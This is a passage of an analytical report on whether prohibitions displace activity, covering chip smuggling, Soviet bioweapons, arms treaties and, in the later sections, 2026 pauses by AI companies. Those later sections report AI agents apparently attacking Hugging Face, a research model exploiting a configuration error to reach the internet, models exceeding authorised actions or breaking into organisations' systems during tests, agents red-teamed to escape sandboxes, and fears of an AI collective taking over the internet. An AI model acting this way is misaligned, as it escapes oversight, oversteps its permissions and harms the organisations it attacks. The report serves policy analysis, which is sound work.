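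The drop in output now looks doubtful. In a 2024 version of the study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily data on more than 36,000 programmers and measured quality as well as quantity. Less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code for a short time after the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The novices may have improved because they spent less time fixing a chatbot's mistakes. So the recovery after two days doesn't by itself show that Italians had regained access, because many may not have needed ChatGPT.

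The evidence on circumvention tools is more convincing, but it doesn't show what share of ChatGPT's Italian users came back. Some may have switched to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology and remained available. Users also faced no penalty under the order, which applied to OpenAI. Researchers facing 20 years in prison would presumably be slower to look for a way around the law.

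### Police and facial recognition

In 2019, San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition, and about twenty other American cities and towns passed similar rules over the next few years. Civil-liberties groups had warned of constant surveillance and wrongful arrests, because some systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned faces.

Police in cities that restrict facial recognition have sometimes asked other agencies to run searches for them. Douglas MacMillan of the *Washington Post* examined police records for *These cities bar facial recognition tech. Police still found ways to access it* (2024). San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies for at least five searches since the city's ban, none of which produced a match. The police department said the requests had broken the rules, but the city had not punished anyone. In Austin, Texas, which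 restricted the technology in 2020, officers had received results from at least 13 searches by a neighbouring department, and some appeared to identify suspects.

These numbers are tiny. New York's police, who are allowed to use the technology, received 9,850 requests for face comparisons in 2019. New York has about ten times as many people as San Francisco, so a similar rate would mean roughly 1,000 requests a year there, or nearly 5,000 in the period MacMillan examined. Five known requests would be about 0.1% of that. The true rate is probably higher, since an officer can telephone a colleague without leaving a record, and San Francisco's police might never have used the technology as heavily as New York's. But if officers had ignored the ban whenever they wanted to, they would surely have left more evidence.

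New Orleans is a worse case. A 2022 ordinance allowed police to use facial recognition only on single photographs, to search for particular suspects in serious crimes, and required officers to report its use. In 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that for about two years a private nonprofit had been continuously scanning the faces of everyone who walked past more than 200 cameras and sending automatic alerts to officers' phones. The police chief had paused the alerts shortly before the report. The hazard ratio here was probably well above 1, because the private system was both more intrusive and less supervised than the one the law allowed.

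### What makes a black market large?

Demand matters most when buyers have no good alternative. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for strict controls, says Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, while annual Chinese demand for the H20 alone is 1.8 million. The center's figures may already be out of date, but they help explain why buyers pay smugglers so much.

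When demand is strong, enforcement can also enrich the smugglers who stay in business. Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Michael Grossman explain why in *The Market for Illegal Goods* (2006). If enforcement raises the black-market price by 50% but buyers cut their purchases by only 10%, total spending rises by 35%. Demand for smuggled CFCs, by contrast, fell over time as the cars that used them were scrapped.

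Products worth a lot for their weight are easier to smuggle. In one of Lui's purchases, 27 servers cost about $7.6 million, or $280,000 each. A typical server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so it is worth more than $2,000 a kilogram. CFC-12 sold for a few tens of dollars a kilogram in the mid-1990s, so a smuggler had to move many times the weight to earn the same amount. But chips have serial numbers, and training a large model requires thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of electricity.

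Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, but it sells mostly through server manufacturers, whose customers may resell the chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that the smuggling happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer." Control therefore depends more on the number of resellers than on the number of chip designers. When police were banned from using facial recognition, any neighbouring department with the software was a possible supplier.

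Penalties deter smugglers only if the authorities catch enough of them. Suppose a smuggler pays 1 for a server, can sell it in China for M, and loses it with probability q. Ignoring other costs, the expected profit is:

(1 − q)M − 1

Smuggling is profitable on average as long as q, the share of shipments seized, is less than 1 − 1/M, where M is the resale price divided by the manufacturer's price. Epoch AI suggests that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the authorities would have to seize between a third and a half of all shipments to make smuggling unprofitable through seizures alone. The risk of prison makes the trade less attractive to people who face it, but it matters less to a buyer in China, where reselling these chips is legal.

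Chip smuggling is limited evidence about an AI treaty because the United States is trying to keep chips out of a country whose government wants them. If China joined a treaty, it would have its own reasons to stop the trade, and Chinese dealers could no longer advertise openly. Illegal CFC-11 production fell when the Chinese government began looking for it. Smuggling to countries outside the treaty would still be a problem, as would cheating by a member government.

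### Why software and knowledge are different

A smuggler needs 1,000 chips to supply 1,000 buyers with one each, but a single computer file can be copied for any number of buyers. Seizing a stolen chip also takes it away from the buyer, while other copies of a file remain after a disk is seized. The number of shipments therefore can't measure a black market in software, because a single leak may supply every buyer.

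A model's weights are a file of this kind. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers only, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly. The largest version's 65 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

Research ideas can be smaller still. If someone found a way to train models with a third of the computation, the essentials might fit in a few pages. Customs officers could not find the idea, and a court could not make people forget it once they had read it. But training a frontier model also takes practical experience that engineers rarely write down, so a foreign laboratory might gain more by hiring an engineer than by stealing a document.

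Whoever obtains the weights or the idea still needs chips to use them. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 H100s could hold it. The draft treaty would let anyone keep 16 without monitoring. A thief could run a stolen model of that size without breaking the chip limit, but running thousands of copies at once or training a successor would take far more hardware.

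## Why were some prohibitions broken in secret and others kept?

Smugglers break bans for money, but governments also break treaties they have signed. The Soviet Union violated the treaty banning biological weapons for about twenty years. Yet several bans with no inspectors appear to have held. The difference seems to depend more on how badly somebody wanted the banned thing than on how well the ban was written.

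### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons everywhere, and in November President Nixon ended the American programme. The British draft also banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, therefore forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons but does not ban research. It also permits dangerous microbes in quantities suited to "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*, so whether a flask of anthrax is legal depends on what its owner intends to do with it.

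At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme. Scientists were to use genetic engineering, then new, to make germs deadlier, hardier or resistant to antibiotics. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, including seven or eight factories that could together have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. By 1990 the military had tested 13 agents with their delivery systems.

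Kenneth Alibek, a senior manager who defected in 1992, gave higher figures. He told Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities at Biopreparat, the programme's civilian arm, which had over half of all the staff (Alibek, 1999, *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*). That would put the whole workforce below 64,000.

Biopreparat was also the main disguise. Outsiders saw a pharmaceutical organisation, and other weapons work went on under the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. The disguise worked because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for bombs. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that officials gave the programme a higher classification than nuclear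 weapons because, unlike nuclear weapons, it was illegal.

An accident nearly exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme in April 1979, when maintenance staff at a military plant in Sverdlovsk failed to replace a filter and anthrax spores blew out over the neighbourhood. At least 68 people died, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) recounts how American analysts went back through satellite images, found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant, and concluded that the spores had come from there.

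The CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had long campaigned against germ weapons, to check the evidence. He doubted the intelligence reports for over a decade, even though dozens of people had died in a large city, and in 1988 he called the meat story "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax. Russia did not let him visit until 1992. His team found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and their paper, whose abstract appears in the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, concluded that the spores had escaped from the plant.

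The work also moved after the accident. Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief, later said he had thought the laboratories were scrapped but that "the laboratories were simply moved to another oblast" (a province). Wampler and Blanton add that Moscow set up a new plant at Stepnogorsk, an isolated city in Kazakhstan, where Alibek developed a strain three times as lethal as the one from Sverdlovsk. This is a kind of displacement, but the accident caused it, not the ban.

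### How it came out

Western intelligence about the Soviet biological weapons programme was "meager and often of dubious value" for most of the 1970s, according to Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, as summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The breakthrough came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a major laboratory, defected to Britain.

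Even then the programme did not stop. Leitenberg writes that American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government about it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied that it existed. In 1992 Yeltsin admitted that it existed and signed a decree barring further work (Los Angeles Times, 1992), but he left the same officers in charge. Russia agreed that September to let outsiders into its military laboratories, but its negotiators talked until 1996 without granting access, and the three main sites are still closed to outsiders.

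The programme had been secret since it began in 1928, and the leadership approved its expansion before it signed the ban, so the ban did not drive the work underground. In terms of the leakage formula, most of this work would have happened anyway.

The Soviet motives are still partly unknown because the key documents remain classified. Zilinskas attributes much of the decision to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who wanted money for his backward field and reportedly told colleagues that if you "offer one weapon" the Communist Party will pay. Many Soviet officials also believed that the Americans were cheating, a belief the FBI and the U.S. Army had deliberately encouraged. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States still had a secret programme. Nobody has found proof that this influenced the Soviet decision, but it was a particularly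 bad message to send while negotiating a ban.

### Would inspectors have stopped it?

Tucker argues in *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol* that the convention could not prevent systematic violations because it lacked an enforcement mechanism. I think this is right but incomplete. The United States was bound by the same treaty, also without inspectors, and as far as anyone has shown, it complied. Its generals thought germ weapons had little military use, and an American president would have had to hide a programme from Congress and the press. Some Soviet officers also doubted the weapons' value, according to Zilinskas, but they lost the argument in private.

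Inspectors might have made the programme smaller or more expensive to hide, but they could hardly have forced a government to open a military base it was determined to keep closed.

The treaty still has no inspectors. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant sites and accept visits, but the United States rejected it in July 2001, saying it would not improve compliance and could harm American security and business. The only formal remedy is a complaint to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia filed one in 2022 with allegations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted down its request for an investigation. A working group that covers verification is due to report to a conference in 2027, but it had only five days of negotiation left after its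 August 2026 session, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

### Chemical weapons, with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, has nearly all the checks that the biological treaty lacks. Each member must declare its weapons and the factories that made them, then destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague watch. The OPCW says its inspectors are continuously present at destruction plants, with cameras on the process and access to the records. They also visit ordinary chemical factories that handle ingredients for weapons.

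By July 2023, when a plant in Kentucky destroyed the last rocket in the American chemical weapons stockpile, the OPCW had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Eight states had declared stocks, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. This is the largest verified disarmament of its type, but the figure covers only declared stocks, and This Is Beirut reports that some governments are thought to have kept secret reserves.

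Syria certainly kept some chemical weapons capability after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. It joined after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened to bomb. The New Arab's *Syria's chemical weapon stash '100 percent destroyed'* reports that contractors finished destroying about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals in early 2016. In April 2017, Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. International investigators blamed the government for that attack and for several others that used chlorine, a common industrial chemical that nobody can remove from a country.

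Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in September 2017. Less than six months later, somebody smeared Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, on a former spy's door handle in the English city of Salisbury. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Watching the destruction of thousands of tonnes of shells gives an inspector no way of knowing about a laboratory that makes a few grams of nerve agent.

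Members can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any suspicious site. In the treaty's first 25 years no member did, perhaps because a search that found nothing would have embarrassed the accuser.

The convention probably contributed to the disarmament, but demand for chemical weapons was already falling. Troops with masks and suits can survive most chemical attacks, and Zilinskas quotes a Soviet general as saying that nuclear weapons had made chemical ones insignificant. In 1985, eight years before the treaty opened for signature, Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile. The later violators used the weapons against civilians without masks and against individuals, because the weapons still worked well against those targets.

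### The Khan network and the spread of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of a ban because governments want them so much. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states could keep theirs, and the other states that joined agreed not to acquire any and to accept inspections of their nuclear material. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, built a private business that helped states evade the treaty.

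A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch engineering firm in the early 1970s and took home designs for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the type of uranium needed for a bomb. Pakistan had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Khan helped it become a nuclear power using parts he bought from European companies, many of which believed or pretended to believe the orders were harmless. From the 1980s, he and his partners used the same contacts to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

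The network divided the work on Libya's order among several countries. A factory in Malaysia made precision parts and later said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. A company in Dubai handled the shipping, and engineers and suppliers in Switzerland, Turkey and South Africa provided other equipment. Libya wanted 10,000 advanced centrifuges. Each could do about 5 units of enrichment work a year, and a simple bomb takes about 5,000 units, so the complete plant could have made enough material for roughly ten bombs a year. The network also supplied drawings of a warhead.

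American and British intelligence agencies had infiltrated A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network. In October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted to an Italian port, and two months later Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and the president pardoned him the next day. Inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had not found the network because they mainly checked material that governments had declared.

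A. Q. Khan's private supply network could sell centrifuges and drawings much more easily than the experience needed to run them. Libya never got its centrifuge plant working, though Iran built an enrichment industry on a design that came from Khan. North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges but used plutonium from its own reactor for its first test in 2006.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea is the only country to have joined it, left and built a bomb. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining.

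The Non-Proliferation Treaty only partly explains why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Sweden looked into making a bomb and decided it was not worth building. The United States was able to press South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes because both depended on American protection. Still, inspections made a secret programme slower and riskier, and a government that had signed the treaty had to explain to its neighbours why it wanted enriched uranium. Dozens of countries have had the engineers and the money to build a bomb, so the small number of nuclear states is due in large part to politics as well as technical difficulty.

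### Human cloning

Nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. In 1996 Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed, and dozens of countries then banned using the technique to make babies. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl, but it never allowed an independent test.

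In the United States, Congress never managed to pass a general federal ban on cloning people, though some states ban it and the FDA claims authority over any attempt. No cloned person is known to have been born there either, which suggests that the laws elsewhere were not the main obstacle.

Cloning mammals has proved difficult. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs. When Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018, they had used 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy infants. At that rate, a doctor cloning humans would need about ten women for each baby and would have to expect many miscarriages and perhaps deformed children. Few people want a clone enough to accept this when donated eggs or sperm can give them a child. But people already pay around $50,000 to clone a dog, which suggests that some wealthy people might pay for a human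 clone if the procedure became safe. He Jiankui's gene-edited twins show that one scientist is enough to break a taboo in this field, so the ban on human cloning may not yet have been seriously tested.

### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. This is one of very few cases in which they banned a weapon before any army had used it widely. China had been advertising a portable model that year, and the United States cancelled a similar system just before the agreement. The ban has no inspectors, but no army is known to have blinded enemy soldiers on a large scale with lasers since then.

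The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned against blinding lasers by stressing the horror of mass blindness, which probably embarrassed governments into giving up projects that were close to deployment. But governments gave up little, because a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead. Lasers also need a clear line of sight, and smoke weakens the beam.

The definition also let armies keep the laser uses they most wanted: measuring distances, guiding bombs, destroying drones and temporarily dazzling people. The ban does not cover blindness caused as a side effect. A beam that dazzles at one distance can injure at another, so a violation would be hard to prove. Pilots have reported lasers being aimed at them from foreign ships and bases, and in 2018 the Pentagon said that two American airmen had suffered minor eye injuries from a laser near a Chinese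 base in Djibouti.

### Mirror-image bacteria

The molecules of life are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA twists to the right. Chemists can already make short mirror-image versions, and a bacterium made entirely of them would in theory live and reproduce. In December 2024, 38 scientists, several of whom had been working towards such a cell, warned in *Science* that nobody should build one. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules and might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that limit natural bacteria might not be able to attack it either. If it escaped and found enough food, it could infect people, animals and plants, and nobody knows how to get rid of it.

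"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", a 2024 paper in Science, asked governments and charities not to fund work on creating mirror cells, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural cells. Kate Adamala, a biologist in Minnesota who had a grant to pursue mirror cells, gave up the work. The refusal is voluntary, so breaking it is not a crime and nobody enforces it.

The restraint on making mirror bacteria is also the easiest to overrate. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so two years without one tells us almost nothing about whether their warning worked. They also gave up little. Mirror molecules may make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make the molecules without a living cell. Some researchers have already objected to extending the limits to mirror-image enzymes and the machinery that makes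 proteins. The restraint will face a harder test if a company finds that a mirror cell would make these drugs much more cheaply.

Encouragingly, the people best able to make mirror bacteria stopped before anyone had built a business or a weapons programme on the work. They also had a selfish reason to stop, because a mirror bacterium would be as dangerous to them as to everyone else, whereas Soviet generals could hope to vaccinate their own side against their weapons.

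### The cases side by side

| | Military value | Visibility | Who could do it | Verification | Stigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Disputed | Low | Dozens of states | None | Strong |
| Chemical weapons | Moderate, falling | High for stockpiles, low for small amounts | Dozens of states | Inspections of declared sites | Strong |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | High for reactors and tests, lower for centrifuges | Dozens of states, given time | Inspections, mainly of declared material | Strong against use, weaker against possession |
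| Human cloning | None | Low until birth | Perhaps dozens of laboratories | None | Strong |
| Blinding lasers | Low | Injuries are visible, intent is not | Many states | None | Moderate |
| Mirror bacteria | Low, hard to control | Low | Nobody yet | None | New |

These ratings are rough judgements, and six cases are too few to prove much. The three bans that have apparently held have no verification, so verification does not separate the kept bans from the broken ones. They held where almost nobody had a strong reason to cheat. Inspections seem to matter most when demand is real but not overwhelming. A government considering a chemical arsenal, for example, must then weigh it against the risk of exposure, and many decide it is not worth it.

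Stigma protects a ban less than it seems to. It helped to end the American laser project and gives scientists a reason to shun anyone who clones a human. But the Soviet Union spent decades accusing the United States of germ warfare while preparing to wage it. Soviet leaders understood the stigma well, and they responded by lying more carefully rather than stopping the work.

A small number of capable actors helps only if those actors agree. Two superpowers dominated biological weapons in 1972, and one of them cheated.

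### What the record leaves out

These comparisons depend on which violations have been discovered. If Pasechnik had not defected, the Biological Weapons Convention might have been counted as a success for much longer.

A lack of detected violations is better evidence of compliance when violations are easier to detect. Suppose there is a 30% chance that some government is secretly breaking a treaty. If outsiders had a 50% chance of detecting the violation within ten years, ten years without a detection would reduce the 30% to about 18%. If they had only a 10% chance, it would fall to about 28%. The lack of detected violations is therefore good evidence that nobody has cloned a baby or used a laser to blind hundreds of soldiers, but very weak evidence that no biological laboratory is doing banned work.

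Technologies that nobody pursued also distort the record. Governments readily ban things they do not want, as when they agreed in 1976 not to use the weather as a weapon, and such treaties make prohibition look more effective than it is. Scientists may also have dropped dangerous ideas early and quietly, because a colleague warned them or a funder refused. Historians can't count those cases, so restraint may look rarer than it is. I don't know which effect is larger.

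### Which of these does AI resemble?

A ban on frontier AI would have some of the features that helped other bans hold. Large training runs need so many chips and so much electricity that hiding one would be more like hiding uranium enrichment than hiding anthrax production. Only a few companies work at the frontier, and they employ many people who could reveal a violation. If political leaders came to believe that they could not control a superintelligence, they would also have the same selfish reason to stop as they have with mirror bacteria. Developers could not openly sell a hidden system, so secrecy would remove much of the commercial motive.

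Most of the other features suggest that a ban on AI research would be hard to keep. The possible military value is very high, and governments do not agree that the technology would destroy its owner. A data centre that serves customers can also train a forbidden model, just as a vaccine factory can also make biological weapons. Hundreds of millions of people use AI openly, so a ban on the next model could not draw on the disgust that people feel for nerve gas or human cloning. The number of capable actors will grow as training gets cheaper. The ban would also cover research, the one area that the negotiators of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention decided to leave out altogether.

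Defectors may be less likely to expose secret research than the Soviet case suggests. If Biopreparat had an average of 20,000 staff over the 17 years before Pasechnik left, it produced one important defector in 340,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a secret AI laboratory with 300 staff would go over a thousand years, on average, before someone exposed it. The rate would surely be far higher in an open country, because Soviet citizens could rarely travel and most of the staff knew little. If it were a thousand times higher, a leak would take a little over a year on average. But if AI systems take over much of the research, as Scher expects, a project might have only 20 human staff, so fewer people might regret joining it.

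Nuclear weapons are probably the closest match to AI overall, because they are highly valued and require bulky equipment that few suppliers make. Most countries able to build a bomb have not built one, which supporters of an AI treaty can cite. But the comparison is seriously flawed because the nuclear treaty let the five strongest powers keep their weapons and asked the others to go without. An AI treaty would have to stop the United States and China first, so the biological convention is the more relevant precedent for asking two rivals to give up a weapon that each suspects the other of wanting.

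## If one company or country stops, do its rivals carry on?

No country has stopped its frontier AI research, but several American companies paused parts of theirs in 2026. Their rivals mostly carried on. Most of what the rivals released was nearly finished before anybody paused, which weakens the evidence that the work moved to them.

### The company pauses of 2026

On 18 August OpenAI said it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. About a month earlier the company had found that its own agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

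Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. But Anthropic also said at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI's pause hardly interrupted its business, since it began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

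OpenAI paused again later that month, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet on 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, after tightening security and blocking internet access. The pause lasted eleven days at most. In that time OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found.

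In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a product, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Mark Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first for a restricted group of users.

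Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released two more models on 9 November. On 30 November it announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that it may extend the training delay if its security has not improved enough by January.

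### Why this sequence does not show displacement

A company cannot plan, train and test a frontier model in two weeks. Rivals would almost certainly have released their August and September models whatever OpenAI did, so those models count toward E₀ in the leakage formula, the work that would have happened elsewhere anyway.

If OpenAI's pause had moved work to its rivals, one of them might have brought forward a training run, hired researchers who had nothing to do, or rented chips that OpenAI no longer needed. No company has said it did any of these things, and they would have made little sense during a pause that everyone expected to end within weeks.

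Customers' spending could also move research to rivals, but more slowly. If OpenAI has no GPT-6.1 to sell, some buyers will choose Claude or Gemini, and their money will help pay for the next round of research at Anthropic or Google. This effect might take a year to show up, and it would be hard to distinguish from customers changing suppliers for other reasons.

The pauses by Anthropic and Meta don't show that one company's restraint leads another to hold back. Anthropic had its own reasons to stop and check, because its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests.

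A company that pauses can lose its lead. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches article about Anthropic, quotes an October post in which chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei has an interest in emphasising what Anthropic gave up. But even on his account, rivals caught up by doing their own work, and Anthropic's delay didn't necessarily make them do more of it.

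### Anthropic drops its pledge to stop

From 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped this promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. Under the new version it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The company's main reason was that others would carry on. It argued that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that promises by one company made little sense while its competitors raced ahead.

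Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned that without a fixed line the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company most, which for an AI company is when rivals are close behind. The new policy removes the promise in that situation.

Suppose three companies are within two months of each other and each has a policy like Anthropic's. None has a significant lead, so none pauses, even if all three believe their next models are dangerous and would stop if the others did. Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about a later Anthropic pledge, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because it applied only if every rival slowed down too.

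### Calls to slow down together

An agreement among the companies would avoid this problem. Employees of AI companies raised the issue in a letter in July, and Amodei proposed a plan in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate the development of its successors and because the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved like a fanatical collective. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a collective could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

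In the plan's first step, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that others could check whether it kept its commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei notes that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government help, presumably because rivals who agree to hold back their products could breach competition law.

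He does not want training to stop. He wrote that pausing made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the chief executives of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the proposal, and that OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

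Some critics object to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A limit on progress does tend to preserve companies' relative positions. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, also fears government control. Freedom Bunker quotes his complaint that Amodei would give officials a kill switch without explaining who would control the officials.

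*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The recommended limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exception for safety work.

If a company finishes a frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait takes up about 8% of that time and a 90-day wait about half. Neither wait stops the company from using its previous model for research. This matters because METR found in November that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast.

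Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait is almost too small to discuss. He imagines that once AI is improving itself, it might need only six more generations of Claude to reach extremely high levels of ability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days.

Outsiders cannot easily confirm the longer training delay because, as Tech Trenches observes, they never saw the original date and will not see when training starts. Tech Trenches does accept that there was some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one of more than a month in its stock-market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in those documents that safety measures could make it fall behind its competitors.

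Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down before its rivals agreed to do the same, which its February reasoning seemed to rule out. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a field where, he says, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right about the gap, a company can delay for weeks on its own and stay competitive, but a year's delay would put it well behind.

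### How far behind is China?

Whether an American ban would hand the work to China depends partly on how close Chinese AI is to American AI. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best models. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

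Neither figure is a full comparison of the two countries. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, but they may have better ones they have not released. American companies certainly do, since OpenAI had a GPT-6.1 that it decided not to sell. A cyber test is also weak evidence of how well a model does scientific research or plans a long project.

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that China would take about six months to catch up after an American pause. However, all of these estimates describe a race in which the leader continues its work.

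### Would a follower slow down too?

A country close behind the leader might progress more slowly if it had to lead. Chinese companies can train models on the answers of stronger American models, a practice called distillation. They read American papers and train largely on American-designed chips, including smuggled ones. They also learn from American results which goals are achievable, so they run fewer failed experiments. If American companies stopped their research, much of this help would end.

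Suppose China is six months behind the United States, measured in months of work at today's American pace. If Chinese companies keep up that pace after an American ban, the ban delays the world's most advanced AI by the same six months and gives China the lead.

If Chinese companies can manage only half that speed once they have nobody to copy, the delay grows. In the two years after the ban, they spend 6 months catching up and 18 months moving at half speed, which puts them 9 months of progress past the point where the Americans stopped. Without the ban, the Americans would have got there in 9 months, so the delay is now 15 months, although China still has the lead.

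An American ban might not slow Chinese companies much. The existing models and papers would still be available, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also publish important methods of their own. Distilling American models would become less useful as Chinese models caught up with them, but a Chinese model that had reached today's American level could itself speed up research, as Claude apparently does at Anthropic.

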